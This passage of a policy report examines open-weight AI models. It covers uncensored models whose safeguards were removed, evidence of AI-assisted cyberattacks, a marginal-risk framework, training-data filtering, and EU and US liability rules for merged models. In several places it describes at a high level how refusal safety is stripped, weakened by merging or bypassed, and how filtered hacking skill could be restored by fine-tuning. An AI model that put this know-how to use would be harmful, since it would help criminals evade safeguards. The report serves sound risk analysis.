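The number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to 338 after a developer released a tool in late 2025 that automated most of the work. Three accounts made 52 percent of the quantised copies. Removing those accounts from Hugging Face might not solve the problem, because one has since disappeared from the site and 10a Labs says its models still circulate as copies. At least one of the three also converts thousands of ordinary models, so removing it would hurt legitimate users.

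An earlier paper, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found a similar number of uncensored models: 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models, or about 1.7 percent. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, but the average is misleading because the ten most popular had at least 2.5 million each. Removing safeguards doesn't always work completely. According to 10a Labs, another study found that uncensored models complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests.

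10a Labs identified 1,643 public software projects on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model, and classified 411 of them, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, including nine malware generators. The other 75 percent, which included chatbots, document-processing tools and many of the security tools, could have legitimate or harmful uses. 10a Labs used an AI model to classify the projects, without human checks, and a public project is not evidence of a crime. Serious criminals may also avoid publishing their code.

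Some people have good reasons to want a model without safeguards. Security staff test their own networks by attacking them, and Kapoor and colleagues mention researchers who needed a model that could imitate toxic speech in order to study it. A count of uncensored models therefore measures demand for fewer restrictions, only part of which is criminal.

#### Cyberattacks with open models

By late 2026 there was official evidence that attackers use open-weight models. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency blamed the wide availability of attack software, which criminals combine with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers provide access to proprietary models without the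 developer's permission, so criminals could use those models even though the weights were private.

The agency did not say how many attacks used open-weight models and how many used resold access. It said that attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

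### Marginal risk

It isn't enough to show that criminals use open-weight models, because they also use search engines, email and proprietary AI. Kapoor and colleagues therefore focus on marginal risk, which is the harm that releasing a model adds to what people could already do without it. They propose six steps for assessing it. Here they are applied to cyberattacks, with the evidence from late 2026:

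| Step | Cyberattacks that use open-weight models |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat: who would do what, and with what resources? | Criminals, and possibly some states, use a model inside attack software to find and exploit weak points in many networks at once. |
| 2. Estimate the existing risk without open models. | It was already high. Attackers had automated tools for finding flaws, and some now buy illegal access to proprietary models. |
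| 3. List the existing defences. | Installing updates, protecting passwords and watching for intruders would stop most of these attacks, but many organisations neglect them. |
| 4. Look for evidence of added harm. | Attacks with AI are faster and cheaper. The share that depends on open-weight models is unknown. |
| 5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. | Defenders can use AI to find flaws first, and the attacks are currently easy to detect. |
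| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. | Attackers may learn to be quieter, open-weight models will improve, and resold access may become harder to get. |

Open-weight models probably add to the risk, mainly by lowering attackers' costs, but nobody can say by how much. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues examined automated searches for software flaws. They judged the marginal risk from open models low and knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using them this way. The NCSC's account covers a wider range of attacks, but it means that the lack of known cases is no longer a good reason for confidence.

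Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about sexual deepfakes, where they judged the risk from open image models considerable. People could already make such images with photo-editing software, and one earlier automated service had produced more than 100,000 of them. But open models let people without any skill make pictures of a specific person on an ordinary laptop, and the makers of the models couldn't stop them. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to withdraw the general models, but they thought platforms could still act against adapters made for this purpose.

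The framework is useful because it makes people state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six omitted or only partly covered at least one step. But the answer can depend heavily on the baseline. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent of the tasks (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot's earlier K3 had solved 33.3 percent, and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, solved 85.7 percent. K3.1 Pro is therefore much more capable than K3 on this test but adds nothing to what DeepSeek had already released.

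If every developer compares its new model with the best one already available, each release can seem to add little risk while the total keeps rising, so developers also need to compare each release with an earlier, fixed point. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework covers only risks people have already thought of and doesn't weigh a release's risks against its benefits.

Comparisons with proprietary models need similar care. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that K3 got to step 17 on average, and the most capable American models to step 28.5. But TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which the public versions keep on. K3's own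 safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so a criminal might get more practical help from K3 than from the public versions of the stronger American models.

### Weighing a permanent release

Hadley (2026), who runs Tech Against Terrorism, notes in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a proprietary model can see who is using it and why, and can update, restrict or withdraw it after discovering a problem. A developer that has published the weights can only ask hubs and hosting companies to stop offering them. Existing copies keep working, and the developer can't see what people do with them on their own computers.

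These controls are less reliable than they sound. The illegal resellers in the NCSC's account show that banned users can sometimes get back in. Kapoor and colleagues add that misuse is hard to recognise even when a developer can see every request. A programmer who asks a model to find flaws in code may want to repair it or attack it, and both requests can look identical.

Open weights also let outsiders find problems that the developer missed or kept quiet about. Most of the research on safeguards and backdoors described here needed direct access to a model's weights, because the researchers had to fine-tune, merge or inspect the models. Companies and governments that use proprietary models benefit from its findings. Widespread use of open-weight models may also be safer than relying on one or two proprietary ones, because people adapt their copies differently, so the same fault is less likely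 to affect everyone.

Open-weight models also have defensive benefits. A bank or power company can use one to search its own software for flaws without sending the code to anyone. AI has already helped developers find and fix flaws faster. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes NCSC head Richard Horne as saying that the team behind the Linux operating system had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. But this evidence covers AI in general, and proprietary models may have done much of that work.

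Attackers may benefit sooner than defenders. In September, Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if an automated attempt fails, but a hospital that lets an AI system change its network could shut itself down. A long-term advantage for defenders would not undo the damage from an early wave of attacks.

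For most small and older models, the benefits of release seem clearly to outweigh the risks, because criminals have better options and the models help a great many people. The case for release is weaker when a model is much better at something dangerous than anything already available. Developers can release weights later but can't take them back, which is a reason to test such a model thoroughly first and to let outsiders test it as well.

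One way to do this is to offer the model as a hosted service before publishing the weights. The British and American institutes tested K3 before Moonshot released its weights, and K3.1 Pro was available as a service for about twelve days before its weights came out. Twelve days is long enough to find an obvious problem, but probably too short for a careful outside review. Testing also helps only if the developer acts on the results, and Moonshot released K3's weights after the institutes had found that its safeguards didn't work against hacking requests.

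### Filtering what a model learns

Since people can remove a model's refusals, some developers try to prevent it from learning dangerous things in the first place by finding and deleting the relevant material in its training data. This should be harder to undo than safety training, because someone who wants the model to have a dangerous skill has to teach it that skill instead of just removing its refusals.

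For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts related to biological weapons. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did about as well on everything else. When the team tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, the filtered models resisted more than ten times as well as models with earlier kinds of protection. But filtering didn't stop a model from using dangerous information in its prompt, so it gives less protection when a model can search the web.

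Moonshot tried something similar with a much larger model. Constantin reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training, so that the release wouldn't go beyond what freely available models could already do. Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts for comparison:

| Model | Software flaws exploited in Moonshot's test (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 |
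| K3.1 Pro with the cyberattack material | 90.5 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0 |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the released model kept 83 percent of the unfiltered version's improvement over K3. It became much better at hacking even though Moonshot had tried to limit that skill.

One likely reason is that hacking overlaps with ordinary programming. A model that can analyze a large program and find out why it crashes has most of the skills needed to exploit a flaw, and Moonshot was trying to make K3.1 Pro better at that kind of work. Knowledge about a particular disease is easier to separate from the rest of biology. Moonshot also began filtering late. K3.1 Pro is K3 with a great deal of further training, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains, so the filter could not remove anything K3 had already learned.

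It's also unclear how long the reduction will last. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can fine-tune K3.1 Pro, which already solves four-fifths of the tasks, on public material about hacking. The *Deep Ignorance* results don't settle this, because those models were hundreds of times smaller and had never been trained on the filtered material. Filtering also disadvantages defenders, since a security team that downloads K3.1 Pro to look for flaws in its own software gets the weaker version unless it does the extra training itself.

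## Responsibility when a model has many makers

When a proprietary model causes harm, the company that trained it usually also chose the data, built the safeguards and ran the service. With a merged model, different people do each of these jobs, and they may never have been in contact.

In a hypothetical case, an Italian company sells hospitals a program that reads patients' notes and suggests drug doses. To build it, the company downloads three fine-tuned versions of the same open-weight base model and merges them by task arithmetic. A university trained one on medical questions, a hobbyist trained another on Italian text, and a small software firm trained the third to follow instructions. Each of the three models accounts for kidney disease when suggesting a dose, but the merged model sometimes doesn't. A doctor follows one of its suggestions, and a patient with failing kidneys takes too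 much blood thinner and bleeds badly.

| Who | What they controlled | What they probably didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer | The original training and safety training | That anyone would use the model to suggest doses |
| The three fine-tuners | The changes each of them made | Which other models theirs would be merged with |
| Supplier | The choice of models, their proportions, the tests and the finished product | What data the four models had trained on |
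| Hub | Whether the files stay available | How well any of the models works |
| Hospital | Who uses the program and how carefully they check it | That the program contains a merged model |

### The problem of many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the phrase "many hands" to computing in the 1990s. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) explains that she was describing software made by so many people that "it may not be obvious who is to blame" for a failure. This can happen inside a single company, where separate teams write different parts of a program and no one person makes all the decisions. Proprietary models therefore have the problem too, but an injured customer at least knows which company to complain to.

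Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, extend the argument to systems that several organisations build. Each organisation can see only a short way along the chain, a limit the paper calls the "accountability horizon". *Position is Power* (2025) applies the idea to the hidden instructions that companies add to a language model. Several companies may add instructions without seeing one another's, and a biased answer may come from the combination. Merging models can have the same effect, but each contribution is a change to the weights, which is harder to read than an instruction.

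Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* and found that dividing work into modules affects what people feel responsible for. According to the summary in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), people take responsibility for the components they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain. The university in the invented case could truthfully reply that its own model gave safe doses.

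*No One to Blame* (2026) lists gaps between organisations and the difficulty of tracing causes among the conditions that leave nobody answerable. The supplier could partly trace the cause by rebuilding the merge from different combinations of parents and testing each one. That means seven tests for three parents but 4,095 for twelve. The fault might also appear only when all the parents are present, in which case no single fine-tuner caused it.

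One reply is that somebody always decides to use the model, and that person can be held responsible for the result. A company that builds a product on open-source software can't usually blame the volunteers who wrote it when the product fails, because the company chose the software, could test the finished product, and makes money from the sale. This reply is convincing in the hospital case, because the fault exists only in the merged model and only the supplier could have tested that model before selling it.

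But the supplier may not be able to find every fault. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why risks can stay hidden from the organisation that uses a system. Companies further up the chain may keep what they know confidential, they may not know they have created a risk, or the risk may arise only when the parts interact. The paper proposes keeping that organisation responsible while also holding others to account according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. By that standard, the supplier would carry most of the blame, but a base developer that hid a known fault would share it.

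### European duties for the people who make models

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems that people build with them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

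| Duty | Most general-purpose models | Open-source models that qualify for the exemption | Models with systemic risk, open or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
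| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. The licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model for free. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) ruled out licences that allow only research or that require a further agreement from large users. Kimi K3's revenue condition therefore probably disqualifies it. A licence can still forbid certain dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups.

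Under the exemption, developers do not have to give documentation to companies that build on their model, although this is the information the supplier most needs. The law treats published weights as a form of transparency, but the Commission recognises that an open release may reveal little about the training data, and gives this as the reason open-source developers must still publish a training summary.

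Under the guidelines, if a developer uploads a model to a hub, the developer rather than the hub is the "provider", meaning the one with the legal duties. If a group develops a model together, the provider is usually whoever coordinates the group. The maintainers of Raffel's imaginary CLAMP project would therefore probably have to meet the duties for the whole model.

A developer can avoid being the provider by clearly excluding the European market, as Baidu did with Ernie 5.5 Flash Base. If a company still built that model into a product and sold it in Europe, the Commission would treat the company as the model's provider. The company would also be breaking Baidu's licence.

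#### Why a merge may escape the test for modified models

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the new version. The Commission's test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than a third of the computing power used to train the original as an indication of such a change.

Suppose the base model in the hospital case is Olmo 3, which has 32 billion weights and took about 1.15 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. To reach a third of that, about 3.8 × 10²³ calculations, by ordinary fine-tuning, someone would have to train it on another 2 trillion tokens.

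Merging three models by task arithmetic takes about nine calculations per weight: three subtractions to get the task vectors, three multiplications to scale them, and three additions.

| Work | Approximate number of calculations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one parent on 100 million tokens | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 1 part in 20,000 |
| Fine-tuning all three parents | 5.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1 part in 6,700 |
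| Merging them | 2.9 × 10¹¹ | Less than 1 part in a trillion |

The merge stays far below the threshold even if a regulator counts the work that went into all three parent models. The threshold is based on the expectation that a large change in a model requires a lot of training, but merging can give a model several new skills, or weaken its safeguards, in less than a minute.

The supplier can't be certain of avoiding a provider's obligations, because the one-third figure is only an indication. A regulator could argue that this merge significantly changed the model's capabilities. The guidelines mention merging only to explain that a developer who merges versions of its own model is still working on the same model. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission expects to revise its approach as the technology changes.

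Even if the supplier became the provider of the merged model, it would have to document only its own modification and any data it had used, and the merge used no new training data. The test would reveal little about what the hobbyist's model had learned.

### What the finished product still has to meet

The AI Act protects the patient more through its rules for high-risk systems, which depend on what a product does, not on how much computing went into it. A program that suggests drug doses would normally be a medical device that needs an outside assessment, and the Act treats AI in such devices as high-risk. The supplier would have to manage risks, keep records, show that the program is accurate and robust, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. The hospital would have to follow the instructions and assign competent staff to oversee the program.

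A hospital can also become the provider of an AI system. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, someone becomes the provider if they put their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or give an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. If the hospital had bought a general chatbot and started using it to choose doses, it could have taken on the provider's duties.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the high-risk rules for products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028. Programs already on sale by then will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, but programs meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), delays in writing the technical standards were one reason for the postponement,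 and only one standard for high-risk AI had been published.

If the patient were injured in 2027, the AI Act's high-risk rules would therefore not yet apply, but existing medical-device law would. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) suggested moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, so that most of its high-risk requirements would apply to them through medical-device law instead. The July amendment made that change for machinery but not for medical devices.

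#### Written agreements with strangers

The amended Act also requires the maker of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model or component for it. The agreement must cover the information, technical access and help that the maker needs to comply with the law. People who publish free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

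On a literal reading, the supplier in the hospital case needs an agreement with the base developer, even if the base has an Apache 2.0 licence. If the three fine-tuned models still count as general-purpose, it needs agreements with the university, the software firm and the hobbyist as well. The hobbyist may be anonymous and has no obvious reason to sign. Since the July amendment, the Act also allows a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover for breaking this rule.

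Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, warns that developers may stop offering components for high-risk uses if they can't tell how much information they will have to share. He adds that a company that gets a model through a cloud service may have no contract with the model's developer. CERRE, the think tank that published his paper, received support for the series from companies with an interest in lighter duties, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. His concern is still reasonable for volunteers, who have even less to gain from signing a contract. Another CERRE paper, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), notes that the Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines on these duties. An exemption for small, non-commercial fine-tuners would solve much of the problem.

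### Who pays the patient

Fines under the AI Act go to the authorities, so an injured patient needs a separate claim for compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates the law on defective products and covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The patient has to prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, that she was harmed, and that the defect caused the harm, but she doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

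The patient's strongest claim is against the supplier, which is responsible for its whole product, including components that other people made. The supplier can't avoid the claim by blaming the hobbyist, or by pointing to a contract that limits its liability. She also doesn't need to discover which parent caused the fault:

1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, and the court can then order the supplier to disclose what it knows.
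2. If the supplier fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. If the case is still too technically complex for her to prove, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the supplier has to prove otherwise.

The law in effect solves the problem of many hands by choosing one of them. Claims against the others are harder:

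| Who | Likely position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Supplier | Liable as the manufacturer |
| Base developer | Possibly liable if the base was defective and the release was part of its business |
| University and hobbyist | Exempt if they shared their models as free and open-source software outside any commercial activity |
| Small software firm | Depends on whether it published the model as part of its business |
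| Hub | Probably not liable for hosting the free files |
| Hospital | Not liable as a manufacturer, but the patient could sue it for careless treatment under national law |

The exception for free software protects volunteer developers, but a patient can still claim compensation. According to the directive's recitals, a company that builds free software into a commercial product can be liable for a defect in that software even though its author is not. The company then has nobody to recover the money from, so it has good reason to test strangers' models before using them.

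The base developer's liability is less clear. A free release can still be commercial, since a company may publish weights to attract customers to its cloud service. But the developer could argue that the fault came from the way the supplier combined the models, which is a defence for makers of components. It could also argue that weights aren't a product. The recitals treat AI systems as products but exclude "the mere source code of software", and it is uncertain how a court would classify weights.

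Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies another company's product and puts it on the market becomes its manufacturer. Where product safety rules don't set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance or purpose in a way the original maker hadn't foreseen and creates or increases a danger. A merge could easily meet this test, since the test doesn't depend on how much computing power was used. A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the modification didn't affect, but that would be hard after a merge, which can change nearly every weight.

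If the hospital had merged the models itself, it could be liable as the manufacturer, because the directive covers organisations that make a product for their own use. A hospital with a few skilled programmers might save money by building its own tool but take on a much larger legal risk.

The directive also leaves some victims without a claim. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data files, but not privacy violations or discrimination by themselves. If someone downloads a hobbyist's free merged model at home and is harmed by following its medical advice, they may have no commercial manufacturer to sue.

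### The position in the United States

American state laws on advanced AI concentrate on the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, almost 90 times the total for Olmo 3. The count includes a developer's own later fine-tuning, and the law treats publishing a model's weights as deploying it. A company with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework for such models.

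The law doesn't appear to cover someone who downloads a model above the threshold and fine-tunes it, because it applies to developers who have themselves used, or intend to use, that much computing power. The hospital's supplier would be far below the threshold. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are also aimed at large frontier developers, so they are unlikely to cover a small company's merge.

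An American patient would therefore depend mainly on ordinary state law about negligence and defective products, and courts have differed over whether software counts as a product. Under California's AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The word "modified" should cover people who fine-tune and merge models, but the law doesn't determine how they share the blame.

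Federal policy has mostly concerned whether to encourage open weights and where they come from. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open-weight models, while the House committee chairs later proposed keeping Chinese ones out of federal contract work. The AI LEAD Act, a bill two senators introduced in September 2025, is more relevant to the hospital case. It would let people sue over defective AI products in federal court and would treat a company that substantially modified a product as its developer.

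### What licences can enforce

A developer can forbid medical use in a model's licence, but can act only if it learns of a violation. Most developers don't know who has downloaded their models, and about 15 percent of derivatives on Hugging Face list a different licence from their parent model. The supplier might have seen only a permissive licence on the hobbyist's page.

The developer also needs a legal basis for a claim. Courts have enforced open-source software licences through copyright, which protects code that people write. It is less certain that copyright protects weights, because a training program calculates them. If it doesn't, the developer may have to rely on the licence as a contract, which generally binds only people who accepted it. Someone who got the weights from a third party under the wrong licence may never have accepted the original.

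Licences protect the developer better than they protect the public. The patient normally can't enforce a ban on medical use, because she isn't a party to the licence. But the ban may help the base developer argue that it never intended anyone to use the model for doses. For complete AI systems, as opposed to models, the AI Act excuses a company from helping people who convert its system into a high-risk one, if the company clearly specified that the system was not to become one.

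### What hubs remove

Hubs can act faster than courts, and they mostly apply their own rules. Hugging Face forbids malicious code and sexual content made without consent, among other things. In 2022, it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model fine-tuned on posts from a notoriously abusive web forum. The site doesn't remove models simply for lacking safeguards, and it hosts thousands of uncensored ones.

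In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let people report illegal content and to explain why they remove content. A host can become liable if it knows that content is illegal and leaves it up, but it has no general duty to check everything people upload. This works reasonably well for stolen or plainly criminal material. But a model that gives a wrong dose for one group of patients isn't obviously illegal, and the hub hosting it couldn't know about the fault unless someone reported it.

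The law is stricter about sexual deepfakes. Since 2 December 2026, the amended AI Act has banned companies from offering AI systems designed to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems that can foreseeably be used this way without major technical changes, if they lack reasonable safeguards. A company's duties after people get round its safeguards depend partly on how it released the system, and the amendment's recitals mention open-source releases as one factor. The ban covers AI systems, so it may not reach an adapter that someone uploads by itself. In the United States, the Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, but it does not apply to the models that produce them.

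### Comparing the remedies

Proposals for assigning responsibility differ in whom they burden and in which part of the hospital case they would have changed.

| Remedy | What it would have changed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Named maintainers | Someone would have answered questions about each parent and warned users about faults | Volunteers may stop sharing if they fear legal duties |
| Signed lineage records | The supplier and investigators would have known exactly which files went into the merge | A signature doesn't show that a model is safe or that its description is true |
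| Duties on suppliers and deployers | The supplier would have had to test the merged model before selling it | They don't cover people who use free models at home |
| Duties on hubs | The hub could have required each upload to name its parents, and passed on warnings | A hub can't test millions of models for every possible use |

A signed lineage record uses the same methods that protect software updates. The publisher calculates a checksum for each file, lists the checksums of the parents and the merge recipe, and signs the whole record with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm who signed the record and that nobody has altered it. An open-source tool for signing models, backed by Google, Nvidia and others, is already available. But a publisher can leave details out of the record, and a dishonest publisher can sign a false list of parents. The methods that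 infer a model's parents from its weights could catch some of these false lists.

Named maintainers work better for a shared project like CLAMP, where people already review contributions and publish versions, than for recycling, which depends on people who publish a model and move on. The European Commission's *Recital 89* only encourages developers of open-source components other than general-purpose models to write model cards. That seems about right for a hobbyist with one small adapter, since heavier duties would probably lead to fewer uploads, or more anonymous ones.

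For commercial products, the strongest case is for making the company that assembles and sells the system mainly responsible. It knows the intended use, can test the exact model that people will rely on, and can reject poorly documented parent models. Signed lineage would make this responsibility easier to meet. A hub could also help, with little effort, by keeping a short record of each deleted model, including its checksum and any known faults. Being responsible would give companies a reason to prefer well-documented models, which might persuade more fine-tuners to document theirs.
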